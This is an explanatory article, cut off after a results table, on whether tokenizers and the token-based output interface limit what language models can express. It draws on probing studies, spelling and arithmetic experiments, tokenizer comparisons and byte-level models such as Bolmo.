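# Do text tokens limit what a language model can do with what it knows?

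## The claim and the parts of the interface

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how a sequence continues. Internally it computes with long lists of numbers, but its input and output are normally tokens, which are items from a fixed list of text pieces, each often a word or part of a word. Software converts input text into tokens and output tokens back into text, within a maximum length and usually in a prescribed format. These arrangements make up the model's interface. Several research papers call some part of it a bottleneck. Together, they suggest the broader claim that a language model could do more with what it has learned if the interface did not limit it.

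### From a question to an action

One example is the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed it with "8". For the sizes of the parts, gpt-oss-120b is more useful because anyone can download its weights and its dimensions appear in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

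The sentence goes first to the tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens and later turns tokens back into text. It is fixed before training begins. Most tokenizers come from a procedure called byte-pair encoding, which splits a body of text into bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair into a new item. The resulting list of items is the vocabulary, and V is its size. For gpt-oss-120b, V is 201,088. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2, a 2019 model with 50,257 tokens, in which the word "induction" was token number 14355. The network receives only this number, which doesn't show the word's letters. This causes some of the trouble that models have with spelling and digits.

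The network looks up each token number in a table. The matching row is the token's embedding vector, a list of D numbers, where D is 2,880 in gpt-oss-120b. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 36 in this model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the two kinds of work each layer does. Attention moves information between positions in the sequence, and a component called the multi-layer perceptron processes the information at each position separately. A hidden state is the list of D numbers that the model holds at one position and one layer. It encodes little more than the current token at the bottom of the stack, and a prediction of the next token at the top.

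In between, the model has to get from webs to legs. The Anthropic researchers looked for directions in the hidden state that, on average over many texts, make a given word more likely to appear in the output now or later. In the middle layers they found "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the top answer changed from "8" to "6". Over 50 prompts with an unstated middle step like this one, such swaps made the matching new answer the top one in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represented Texas on the way to "Austin", and it answered "Sacramento" when they replaced Texas with California. Their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the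 prompts they tried, so the example shows that unstated steps occur but not how common they are.

The last hidden state, h, then reaches the output layer, which papers call the LM head. This layer holds a list of D numbers, w_v, for every token v in the vocabulary. It multiplies w_v and h entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives the token's score, z_v. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

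p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u), where u runs over the whole vocabulary.

In gpt-oss-120b, the table of w_v has V = 201,088 rows and D = 2,880 columns, which makes about 579 million numbers. This table and the equally large embedding table together account for 1% of the model's parameters. V is about 70 times D, and *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) points out that scores computed from only D numbers cannot produce every possible distribution over the vocabulary.

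Software now picks one token from the distribution, often but not always the most probable one. Here it picks "8". The token leaves the network as a single whole number, without the "spider" direction or the other probabilities. The program appends the token to the sequence and runs the network again, repeating this until the output is complete, as Microsoft's developer documentation explains. The same loop produces any working the model writes out before its answer, which is called its chain of thought.

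Besides the token, later steps can use internal results from earlier positions, which attention reads from a key-value cache. But at later positions, each result is available only to layers above the one that computed it, so layer 5 can't use a result from layer 20. To make that result available to the lower layers, an ordinary model has to output it as a token. Researchers have built models that feed hidden states back in as input instead, an approach called latent reasoning.

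The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. For gpt-oss-120b, it is 131,072 tokens. Input and output usually share the window. Microsoft gives the example of a 100-token window and the sentence "I heard a dog bark loudly at a cat", which leaves room for 91 more tokens if each word is a token, but only 66 if each character is. The amount of text that fits therefore depends on the tokenizer as well as the window size.

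The tokenizer turns the output back into text, which goes to the harness, the software that supplies the model's inputs, tools and memory and carries out its outputs. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes it as the layer that calls the model, handles tool calls and decides when to stop. The harness relies on the output following a set format. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models on one called harmony, in which special tokens mark where messages begin and end, and a label assigns each message to a channel: analysis for the chain of thought, commentary for tool calls, and final for the answer a user sees. If the output is "8" on the final channel, the harness displays it. If it is a search request, the harness runs the search and adds the result to the context window as more tokens. OpenAI also tells developers to remove the chain of thought of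 past turns from longer conversations, so knowledge the model wrote there may be missing from the context one turn later.

### Three premises

The claim that this interface limits models has no standard statement and no single author. It requires three premises, and different papers state different ones.

1. Tokens are the only way out of the network.
2. Passing through tokens loses knowledge that the model could have used.
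3. The loss limits what the model can do.

The premise that tokens are a language model's only output has the most direct support. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, write that language is these models' "input, their output, and increasingly their internal representation". They also note that most multimodal systems convert images, sound and robot actions into tokens before the language model processes them. *BitLM* (2026) criticizes most work on faster generation for leaving the vocabulary-sized output layer unchanged. But any system that delivers an image, a movement or a hidden state without first choosing items from a vocabulary counts against the premise. Xie and Alanwar mention one such case, in which groups of AI agents pass each other key-value caches instead of text. The premise therefore describes an ordinary chatbot fairly well, but it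 is too strong as a claim about what a network can be connected to.

Showing that tokens lose usable knowledge is harder. The answer "8" leaves out "spider", but no usable knowledge is lost, because the model could have written "spider" if the question had been about the animal. To support the premise, researchers have to find information that is demonstrably in the hidden states but that no reasonable prompt brings out in text. They usually look for it with a probe, a small classifier that they train to read a piece of information from hidden states.

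*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the part of the hidden state that lines up with words the model might produce never accounts for more than 10% of the variation. This does not mean that the model is unable to express 90% of what it knows. In one experiment, Claude continued a text with fixed line lengths and broke the lines in about the right place, but no character count appeared in the word-like part. When the researchers asked for the count, number words appeared there and the model answered "46". The study also swapped the unstated middle step in 90 two-step prompts. Swapping only the word-like part of that step changed the answer to match in 61% of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the word-like part fixed. Much of the remainder seems to be working material rather than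 finished answers, although the method recognizes only concepts that fit into a single token and may miss others.

Unreported information can also get lost before it reaches the tokens. Xie and Alanwar discuss a test of twelve audio models with clips in which the voice contradicts the words, such as a young voice claiming to be old. The models followed the words 64% of the time, even though probes could still read some of the information about the voice inside the language model. In that example, the output layer had a token for the right answer, since "young" is in the vocabulary and is as easy to write as "old".

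Evidence of a limit on capability would be a task that a model fails through one interface and passes through another, even with ample time to write. If the model can still do the task by writing more or calling a tool, the interface has only made it slower. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) argues that discrete tokens have reached a fundamental limit, because a vocabulary that could express whole phrases in one step would have to grow exponentially. That argument is about the amount of computation: each token carries little information, so a model needs many of them.

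Not everyone who describes the interface this way wants to remove it. Xie and Alanwar think language belongs at a model's boundary, where people can read it, and object mainly to its use as the medium inside the model. In *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026), Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues disagree at least in part with the view that tokens are an "artificial bottleneck". They argue that models without tokens still have problems with scale, interpretability and transfer.

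### Two meanings of "beyond frozen weights"

A trained model's parameters, or weights, are usually frozen, meaning that they don't change while people use the model. This is already a limit, because the model cannot permanently learn from what it reads. The claim is that the interface adds a further limit, which can mean two things.

The claim can mean that the interface would still limit a model that kept learning. If an output layer with D inputs cannot express some distribution over V tokens, changing the weights will not fix this. The evidence for this reading consists of proofs that hold for any weights and comparisons between models trained from scratch with different interfaces.

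The claim can also mean that the weights already contain abilities that the present interface leaves unused. We can test this directly by keeping the weights fixed, changing only the interface, and measuring the difference.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, ran such a test on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. The researchers cut from the right instead, giving 8, 492, 079 and 913, which lines the groups up with thousands and millions. On 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers, accuracy rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. They did not retrain the model, and a ten-digit number takes four tokens either way, so extra computation cannot explain the gain. With the tokenizer's usual grouping, the model had solved only about half as many of these problems as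 it could.

The same paper shows that such a result generalizes little. When Zheng and colleagues fed text to the model one character at a time, it did better at counting letters (73.5% against 66.5%) and at describing code (82.9% against 68.6%), but over 20 ordinary benchmarks it kept only 79.4% of its usual performance on average. The interface it was trained with worked better for most purposes.

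The test has a weakness because weights adapt to the interface during training, so changing the interface afterwards can miss what a model trained with a different one would have learned. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) gives an example from arithmetic. Models that had learned to write a result digit by digit did not represent the later digits at the equals sign, while models that had learned to write the whole number as one token represented the full result there. A probe or a new output layer cannot recover digits that the first kind of model has not yet computed. A gain with fixed weights is therefore good evidence that the interface was limiting the model, but the absence of a gain is much weaker evidence that it was not. Tests that let a model write more need a further check, because extra tokens also allow extra computation.

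### Grounding and missing knowledge

An older argument also starts from the fact that language models learn from text. Xie and Alanwar recount that Harnad compared a system whose symbols refer only to other symbols to someone learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Bender and Koller later argued that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot, in principle, learn meaning. Others reply that much of meaning lies in the relations between words, which text does contain. This dispute is about grounding, or whether the model's internal states concern the world at all. The claim about the interface assumes that those states have content and is about whether that content reaches the output. A model could have either problem without the other. A robot with cameras might have well-grounded states but output only one token at a time, while a model trained only on text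 could have an output that carries far more at each step.

A model may also answer wrongly for the simpler reason that it never learned the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate this from failures of recall, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it in most of its gradable responses on at least one of two tasks. Both tasks reproduced the original passage up to the missing item. They counted the fact as known only if the model met the same threshold on each of four differently worded questions, two of which gave the answer and asked for the subject.

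GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, frontier models at the time, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without written reasoning. The definitions widen that gap somewhat, because a single success counts as encoding a fact and a single failure counts as not knowing it. Still, most of these errors were clearly not caused by missing facts. The vocabulary was hardly the cause either, because the same model could write the same name when the prompt resembled the page it had learned from. Other studies have reported "hidden knowledge", which researchers can read from a model's internal states better than from its output probabilities. Calderon and colleagues suspect that in some of these cases a better prompt might have brought the knowledge out. When the models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. For the models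 that reasoned by chain of thought, that reasoning consisted of tokens.

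## What the tokenizer hides from a model

### Byte-pair encoding by hand

Byte-pair encoding is simple enough to run by hand on a text in which, for example, "raw" occurs five times, "straw" three times, "berry" four times and "merry" twice. Each plain English letter is one byte, so the vocabulary begins with the nine letters a, b, e, m, r, s, t, w and y. Each step merges the most frequent pair of neighboring pieces within the words, and ties go to the pair that comes first in the text.

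| Merge | New piece | Count | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ra | 8 | ra·w, s·t·ra·w, b·e·r·r·y, m·e·r·r·y |
| 2 | raw | 8 | raw, s·t·raw, b·e·r·r·y, m·e·r·r·y |
| 3 | er | 6 | raw, s·t·raw, b·er·r·y, m·er·r·y |
| 4 | err | 6 | raw, s·t·raw, b·err·y, m·err·y |
| 5 | erry | 6 | raw, s·t·raw, b·erry, m·erry |
| 6 | berry | 4 | raw, s·t·raw, berry, m·erry |
| 7 | st | 3 | raw, st·raw, berry, m·erry |

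The vocabulary now has 16 entries, and the ordered list of merges is the finished tokenizer. It splits a new word by breaking it into letters and applying the merges in the same order. "Strawberry" does not occur in the text, but the tokenizer splits it into st, raw and berry. Real tokenizers typically split it the same way, according to *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025). An eighth merge would join st and raw, so the word would become straw and berry. The splits depend only on pair counts and on when the developers stop merging.

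Real vocabularies are much larger, so most everyday words are single tokens. Alqahtani and colleagues cite an estimate of over 90% for common words. Most tokenizers also apply fixed rules before merging. They split the text at spaces, so "New York" can't become one token, and they usually attach the space to the word that follows it. As a result, "hello" often has a different token number at the start of a line than in the middle of a sentence.

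The network receives "strawberry" as three numbers, one for each token. The number for "berry" doesn't show that "berry" contains two r's, or that it shares four letters with "merry", because "berry" is a single token while "merry" is split into "m" and "erry".

Digits have a similar problem. Llama's tokenizer groups them by threes from the left, so 1337 becomes 133 and 7. The token 133 stands for 133 when it is alone, for 1,330 in 1337, and for 13,300 in 13372. Attention reaches only earlier tokens, so at the position of 133 the model has no information about how many digits follow. Zheng and colleagues removed this misalignment by grouping from the right, and nearly doubled Llama's arithmetic score. Some other tokenizers give each digit its own token. Groups of three work well for arithmetic if they line up with the thousands, but they work badly for dates, since grouping from the left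 splits the year 2026 into 202 and 6.

### How models learn to spell anyway

Models can work out some spelling from indirect clues. In GPT-2's vocabulary, "dictionary" is one token, while "dictionaries" is split into "diction" and "aries", so the two words share no token. Zheng and colleagues cite the suggestion that such pairs lead a model to learn spelling, because spelling gives it a general way to recognize that the words are related.

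These clues are sparse. Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, compare spelling to common-sense facts that nobody bothers to write down. They express the problem as low mutual information between the surrounding text, x, and the spelling of a word, c:

I(X;C) = E[ log( p(x,c) / (p(x) p(c)) ) ]

E is the average over the training text. If context and spelling were independent, p(x,c) would equal p(x) p(c), so the logarithm and I would both be 0. Cosma and colleagues argue that I is close to 0 for ordinary text. This can't be literally true, because context helps to predict the word, and the word determines its letters. Their argument does support the narrower claim that a model given only token numbers is trained on few passages that connect a number with the letters it stands for.

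They trained small networks from scratch on 19 artificial tasks to see how fast a model learns that connection. Seven tasks moved or removed whole words, and twelve changed letters, for example by deleting every r or reversing a word. None required counting. Each word was a random string of 4, 6 or 8 letters with its own token, so the networks could not rely on meaning or related words. The only clue was that altered words appeared in the text letter by letter.

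The networks learned the word tasks early. On the letter tasks, their accuracy stayed near zero for a long time and then rose suddenly. The rise came later with larger vocabularies and longer words, and the delay grew roughly with the square root of vocabulary size times word length. Cosma and colleagues counted learning as started once accuracy reached 0.5%, which is far below mastery. With 8,192 four-letter words, a network with 10 million parameters had not started learning after 750,000 training steps. One with 45 million parameters started at 180,000 steps, and one with 150 million at 81,000. The smallest network started at 77,000 steps when it was given an extra module of 1 million parameters that gave each token access to its letters. By this comparison, access to the letters sped up the start of learning about as much as making the network 15 times larger.

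Larger networks did learn to spell without seeing letters, so the tokenizer makes spelling harder to learn but not impossible. The difficulty is probably greater on real text. On sentences from Wikipedia, with the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 2, the plain network never learned the letters within the training run, though it was tiny by current standards. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the architecture and randomly varying how the tokenizer splits text, so that the model sees the inside of words more often.

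Trained models contain a good deal of information about spelling. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, trained probes on 16 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They compared the hidden states at a word's own tokens in a statement, such as 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence,' with those at the end of a question about the word's letters. They subtracted what a simple predictor could achieve using facts such as the word's length, to avoid crediting the model with lucky guesses.

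In all 16 models, a word's own tokens carried its first, last and most frequent letters. About 70% of this information was already in the embedding table, before the first layer. Word length, however, was not readable at the word's tokens and appeared only at the end of a question about it.

Asking the question also added information about letters in the later layers, and added much more in large models. For the last letter, the probe on the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, beat the simple predictor by 30.7 percentage points at the word but only 25.7 at the end of the question. For Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, the margin rose from 34.4 to 43.4. So the small model had less information about the letter available where it needed to answer than where it had read the word. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether the later layers compute the letter or only make it easier for a probe to read.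 *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) also reports that embeddings hold incomplete information about a token's letters and that middle and upper layers reconstruct the rest.

### Is letter counting still a weakness?

Language models became notorious for saying that "strawberry" contains two r's, but the leading ones have mostly stopped. In a single run by the AI vendor Opper, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all answered three. This is weak evidence that they can spell, because the question is now famous. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) presents signs that developers trained the answer into recent models. Its screenshots from November 2025 show the best chatbots answering the plain question correctly but getting small variants wrong, as Gemini did with a misspelled "strawberry" that had an extra r and an added parenthesis. ChatGPT's official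 account announced in April 2026 that it could finally count the r's, and TechRadar (2026) reported that users soon got it to make the same kind of mistake with "cranberry". These are anecdotes, and newer models have since replaced the ones involved.

Controlled tests mostly cover smaller, open models. *CharBench* (2025) tested open and commercial models on counting letters and locating them in words, and found an average accuracy of 50.3%. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small models from the Llama-3.2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families scored close to 33%, the level of random guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always gave the same count, usually "1".

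More recent and somewhat larger models do better on related tasks. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Four of the tasks were giving a string's length, saying whether it contains a certain letter, recognizing palindromes, and picking the longest of several strings. With four worked examples in the prompt, models with 27 billion parameters or more scored at least 90% in 25 of 32 combinations of model setting and task. The benchmark does not test counting how often a letter occurs.

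Larni and colleagues ran a good test of whether tokens hide letters from a model. For every English word, they made a random string of the same length. Of 197 comparisons between English and random inputs, 25 showed a clear difference, and in 23 of those models did better on the random strings, even though one would expect unfamiliar strings to be harder. A tokenizer has no ready-made pieces for random strings, so it splits them into shorter tokens, with about 1.9 characters per token against 3.2 for English, which makes more of the letters visible to the model.

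In the same paper, accuracy on the length of English words without written reasoning fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. Tokenization may not explain all of the drop, because words with more tokens are also longer, and the letters in longer words are harder for any reader to count.

Counting is hard for a model even when every letter is visible. When Zheng and colleagues fed Llama words one character at a time, only about a fifth of its letter-counting errors disappeared. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested how many items in a list a model can count. One frontier model was almost always exact up to 317 items and then failed within a narrow range. The limit also depended on how the list was written. Another frontier model could count up to 89 a's separated by commas, but only 19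 separated by section signs. Across 77 models that can run with or without written reasoning, turning reasoning on did not change the typical limit, although it used about 224 times as many tokens.

Failed letter counts are weak evidence that the tokenizer limits today's best models. It does limit small and mid-sized models, and not only in word games. In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang point to maps drawn in text characters and to structured tables, where a model needs details inside tokens. Larni and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked models for the characters between two numbered positions in a document of a few hundred words. The best model got 6.75% right.

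### Sounds

Text shows spelling at least indirectly, but it rarely shows pronunciation. In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) asked how much a model trained only on text represents about sound, and how much the tokenizer limits this. They trained simple probes to tell whether two words rhyme and to predict a word's phonemes (its individual speech sounds) and number of syllables. For rhymes, they used 200 rhyming and 200 non-rhyming pairs, leaving out rhyming pairs with the same last three letters so that the probe couldn't succeed by comparing the spelling of their endings.

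The probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified up to 79.8% of the pairs correctly, compared with about 50% for probes on random numbers, so the knowledge was present, though incomplete. Liao and Shi then put slashes between the letters, so that "boy" became b/o/y and each letter got its own token. The probe's accuracy at the same layer rose to 85.1%. GPT-2 showed a larger gain at one of its middle layers, from 66.2% to 79.1%. However, slashes also give the model more computation per word by lengthening the input, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of making the letters visible.

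For syllables, the study measured the share of gaps between letters where either the tokenizer or the syllable division has a cut, but not both. "Musical" has six gaps. Its syllables are "mu", "si" and "cal", with cuts after the second and fourth letters. If the tokenizer produces "mus" and "ical", its only cut is after the third letter. The two disagree at three of the six gaps, so the distance is 0.5.

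The probe for Llama-3.1-8B explained 94% of the variation in syllable count at its best layer on words with a distance of 0, and 79% on words with a distance above 0.25. This comparison favors the aligned words, so the gap is weaker evidence against badly placed cuts than it looks. If every cut falls on a syllable boundary, the number of tokens equals the number of syllables, and a probe can succeed by counting tokens. GPT-2, a far weaker model, reached 98% on such words. Liao and Shi also found that the misaligned words more often have relatives in other languages, which may make their pronunciation harder to learn for reasons unrelated to the tokenizer.

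Slashes helped models encode sounds better, but did not consistently improve their answers when Liao and Shi asked them directly whether words rhyme. Additional training was more effective. Liao and Shi fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 ordinary conversations, some with phonetic transcriptions added, and on 1,200 examples about sounds. With the same tokenizer, the model improved on all three tasks and lost about one percentage point on general tests of mathematics and knowledge. The tokenizer's original splits had made sounds harder to learn from text, but the model could still use them once the training data made them explicit.

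### One text, many token sequences

A tokenizer always splits the same text in the same way, but other splits decode to the same text. With the 16-entry vocabulary above, "berry" normally becomes one token, but the sequences b·erry, b·err·y, b·er·r·y and b·e·r·r·y also decode to "berry". With a real vocabulary, the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text. Researchers call the sequence the tokenizer produces canonical and all the others non-canonical.

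During its initial training, a model sees almost only canonical token sequences, which can cause trouble when a prompt stops in the middle of a word. If the prompt ends in "strawb", for example, the tokenizer produces "st", "raw" and "b". But in the training text, "raw" was followed by the single token "berry", so the model has hardly ever seen "erry" after "b" and may give the obvious ending a very low probability. Zheng and colleagues note that this problem still affected frontier models in 2025.

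In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) looked for a related failure in the output. They put brackets around 5% of the content words in news articles and told open models with 270 million to 30 billion parameters to replace those words and leave everything else alone. In over 11,000 trials, a notable share of the outputs contained what they call phantom edits, where the model produced different token numbers that decoded to the original word. In one case, a model replaced the single token for "unbelievable" with three tokens, "un", "bel" and "ievable".

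Ayoobi and colleagues conclude that the models were able to find replacement words but treated a change of tokens as a change of words. When they blocked the token numbers involved, phantom edits fell to between 0 and about 5% of trials, and most models also left fewer words unchanged.

The design allows a simpler explanation for many of these cases. In Gemma3-4B, the model analyzed in detail, 72.2% of phantom edits exchanged one token for one other token, mostly the versions of a word with and without a leading space. A word directly after an opening bracket has no space in front of it, so a model that copies the word and drops the bracket will change the token without attempting an edit. The same may be true of some splits, if the vocabulary contains a word only with its leading space. Blocking the tokens doesn't rule this out, because a model that can no longer write the old word has to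 write something else, whatever caused the original failure. The experiment shows that models often fail to replace a word when told to, but it is less clear that the tokenizer is the cause.

The fixed-weights test by Zheng and colleagues covers the input side. It ran Llama and two other instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, with the text split into single characters in one version and the tokens split at random into smaller ones in another. The table shows how much of their normal performance the models kept on average.

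| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Models that were better to begin with kept more of their performance. Their training text had been split into tokens differently, but they could still follow questions spelled out letter by letter. They could not have done this if they had learned nothing about what their tokens contain.

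Some individual scores fell much more than the averages, however. When the text was split into single characters, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.2% to 44.2%, and its score on grade-school math problems fell from 82.0% to 66.0%. The facts needed for MMLU were still in the weights, but the unusual input made them harder to retrieve.

The gains came on tasks that Zheng and colleagues chose because they depend on letters or digits. Besides arithmetic, letter counting and code, Llama improved at inventing phrases whose initials form a given acronym, from 49.7% to 57.4%. But on CUTE, an existing benchmark of spelling and letter manipulation, its score fell from 68.0% to 52.7%. So canonical tokenization holds back some abilities that the weights already contain, but researchers have to test each task to find out which.

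Robustness depended on training. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, responded to single-character input with garbled sentences such as "I aam glade tio hear". They still recognized the words. When asked to repeat a word split in an unusual way, the base version of Llama succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. When asked to tell a misspelled word from one that was only split unusually, they scored 48.2% and 55.8%, where guessing gives 50%. Zheng and colleagues infer that models mistake unusual splits for typing errors, so a base model continues in the same style while an instruction-tuned model answers in normal prose.

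If this is right, a model treats two token sequences for the same word as similar in meaning but different in form. This could explain some genuine phantom edits, since a model that treats "un", "bel" and "ievable" as a variant spelling could count it as a change.

### Changing only the tokenizer

Testing different tokenizers on a model with fixed weights favors the one it was trained with, so a fair comparison requires training a new model for each tokenizer. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained fourteen models with tokenizers from existing systems. The vocabularies ranged from 259 entries, for a tokenizer that reads bytes, to more than 256,000. Every model had the same architecture, about a billion parameters outside its vocabulary tables, the same mix of texts in five languages, and the same starting values wherever vocabularies overlapped.

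The researchers wrote easy questions that most of the models could answer, then altered the text as real users do, by adding typos, leaving out accents, typing Turkish on an English keyboard, or using decorative Unicode letters. They measured the relative drop in accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 0.25.

Across all alterations, the average drop ranged from 0.17 to 0.27. TokenMonster, whose 32,000 entries come only from English text, had the smallest drop. Its method looks ahead before cutting and limits the number of ways to write the same word, for example with and without a leading space. The tradeoff was lower accuracy on the unaltered questions. Noise such as typing errors and stray spaces caused larger drops in the other languages (0.21) than in English (0.15). In Turkish, one missing space in "gün sayısı" ("number of days") led the Llama-3.2 tokenizer to cut the phrase into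 gü, ns, ay and ısı, none of which is a word of the original.

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design matters more for robustness than model size. With the Llama-3.2 tokenizer, the average drop was 0.26 for a model with 300 million parameters and 0.22 for one with 7 billion. But the average drops for twelve of the fourteen tokenizers also lie between 0.22 and 0.26, so for most pairs of common tokenizers, the choice matters about as much as that increase in size. This fits the estimate that nearly all common words are single tokens, which means tokenizers can't differ much on ordinary English.

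The comparison is also somewhat uneven because the models saw different amounts of text. Each trained on about 100 billion tokens, which came to about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-reading model and 471 gigabytes for the model with Gemma-2's tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues trained four more models on equal amounts of text and found that the amount did not explain the differences in robustness.

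Decorative letters caused the largest drop, 0.53 on average, but only 0.11 for the model with XGLM's tokenizer. This tokenizer converts decorative letters to plain ones before splitting the text into tokens, so the model can read them easily but can't write them or tell them apart from plain letters. The tokenizer of Google's older T5 model cannot represent curly braces, which makes T5 a poor fit for many programming languages. Changing a model's weights cannot recover a distinction that its tokenizer removes, although a different spelling or a description in words may work around the loss.

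A vocabulary can also contain glitch tokens, which the model never learned to use. Developers often build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. If a string is common in the first and nearly absent from the second, it gets its own token, but training hardly ever adjusts that token's embedding. The model may then respond to the token erratically or fail to repeat it. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with its own token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Splitting the name into smaller, ordinary pieces would avoid the problem.

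Finally, tokenizers use more tokens for some languages than for others. A vocabulary built mainly from English text contains most English words whole but splits words in other languages into pieces. The developers of LFM2-8B-A1B, a model small enough to run on personal devices, later extended its vocabulary with merges from multilingual text, and Hindi then took about 2.4 times fewer tokens. A Hindi document that the model once needed 12,000 tokens to write now takes 5,000, with one step per token, and a context window of 131,072 tokens holds about 2.4 times as much Hindi as before. The switch required further training, which restored the model's general ability to about its earlier level.

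## Models that read bytes or pixels instead of tokens

If the tokenizer seriously limits language models, a model without one should be able to do more. Developers usually remove it by having the network read bytes, the units in which computers store text. The network then receives every letter. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Hindi letter takes three. A byte has only 256 possible values, so developers no longer have to choose a vocabulary.

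Reading bytes instead of tokens makes sequences longer. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 4.57 bytes per token for Llama 3's tokenizer on English text, so a network that reads single bytes has over four times as many positions to process. Most recent designs therefore group the bytes inside the network. A small local encoder reads the bytes and turns each group, or patch, into one vector. A large global model processes the patches, and a small local decoder turns the results back into bytes.

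The designs differ mainly in where they divide the byte sequence. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) uses a small extra model to estimate how uncertain the next byte is, and starts a new patch where the uncertainty is high. Patches average about four bytes (Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues, *Fast Byte Latent Transformer*, 2026). H-Net learns its boundaries during training. According to *Zonkey* (2026), it places them where the encoder's neighboring hidden states are dissimilar. H-Net can also group the resulting chunks again. In an example from *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), two rounds each shorten the sequence threefold, making it nine times shorter overall.

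### How Bolmo converts a token-based model

In late 2025, all leading language models still used tokenizers. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, suspect that this is because researchers usually train byte-level models from scratch and can't keep up with the constant improvements in data and training that token-based models receive. They instead converted Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The converted model, Bolmo 7B, processes text in five steps:

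1. It looks up a vector for each byte and adds the embedding of the longest token in Olmo's old vocabulary that ends at that byte. At the last letter of "blueberry", this might be "berry".
2. A local encoder with one layer mixes in information from earlier bytes.
3. A boundary predictor compares each byte's vector with the next one and ends the patch if they differ enough.
4. The vector at the last byte of each patch enters Olmo's original layers, which do most of the computation.
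5. A local decoder with four layers combines the result with the byte vectors. It predicts the next byte and whether the patch ends there.

Bolmo's boundary predictor looks one byte ahead because tokenizers also use the text that follows. A typical tokenizer cuts "Wor!" after the r but keeps "World" whole, so the bytes up to the r don't determine whether the token ends there. When Bolmo generates text, the next byte doesn't exist yet, so the predictor can't look ahead. Bolmo's output vocabulary therefore has 512 symbols, with two versions of each byte, one of which also ends the patch.

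The conversion has two stages. In the first, Minixhofer and colleagues froze Olmo's layers and trained only the new parts to imitate the old interface. The boundary predictor learned to reproduce the tokenizer's cuts with over 99% accuracy. The local encoder learned to produce patch vectors that led to the same hidden states, four layers up, as the original embeddings. The local decoder learned to give each patch the probability that Olmo gave the matching token. For a token "cat", that means:

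p("cat") = p(c) · p(a | c) · p(t, end of patch | ca)

This stage used 9.8 billion tokens of text. In the second stage, the researchers trained the whole network on another 39.3 billion, which is less than 1% of a typical budget for training a model from scratch.

### What Bolmo gained and lost

Continued training changes a model even if its interface stays the same. Minixhofer and colleagues therefore also trained the token-based Olmo 3 on the same 39.3 billion tokens of data. The table gives average scores in percent.

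| Tasks | Original Olmo 3 | Olmo 3 after further training | Bolmo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling | 56.0 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| Code | 39.5 | 37.8 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 66.3 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 77.7 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| Other questions and text completion | 72.4 | 71.7 | 70.9 |

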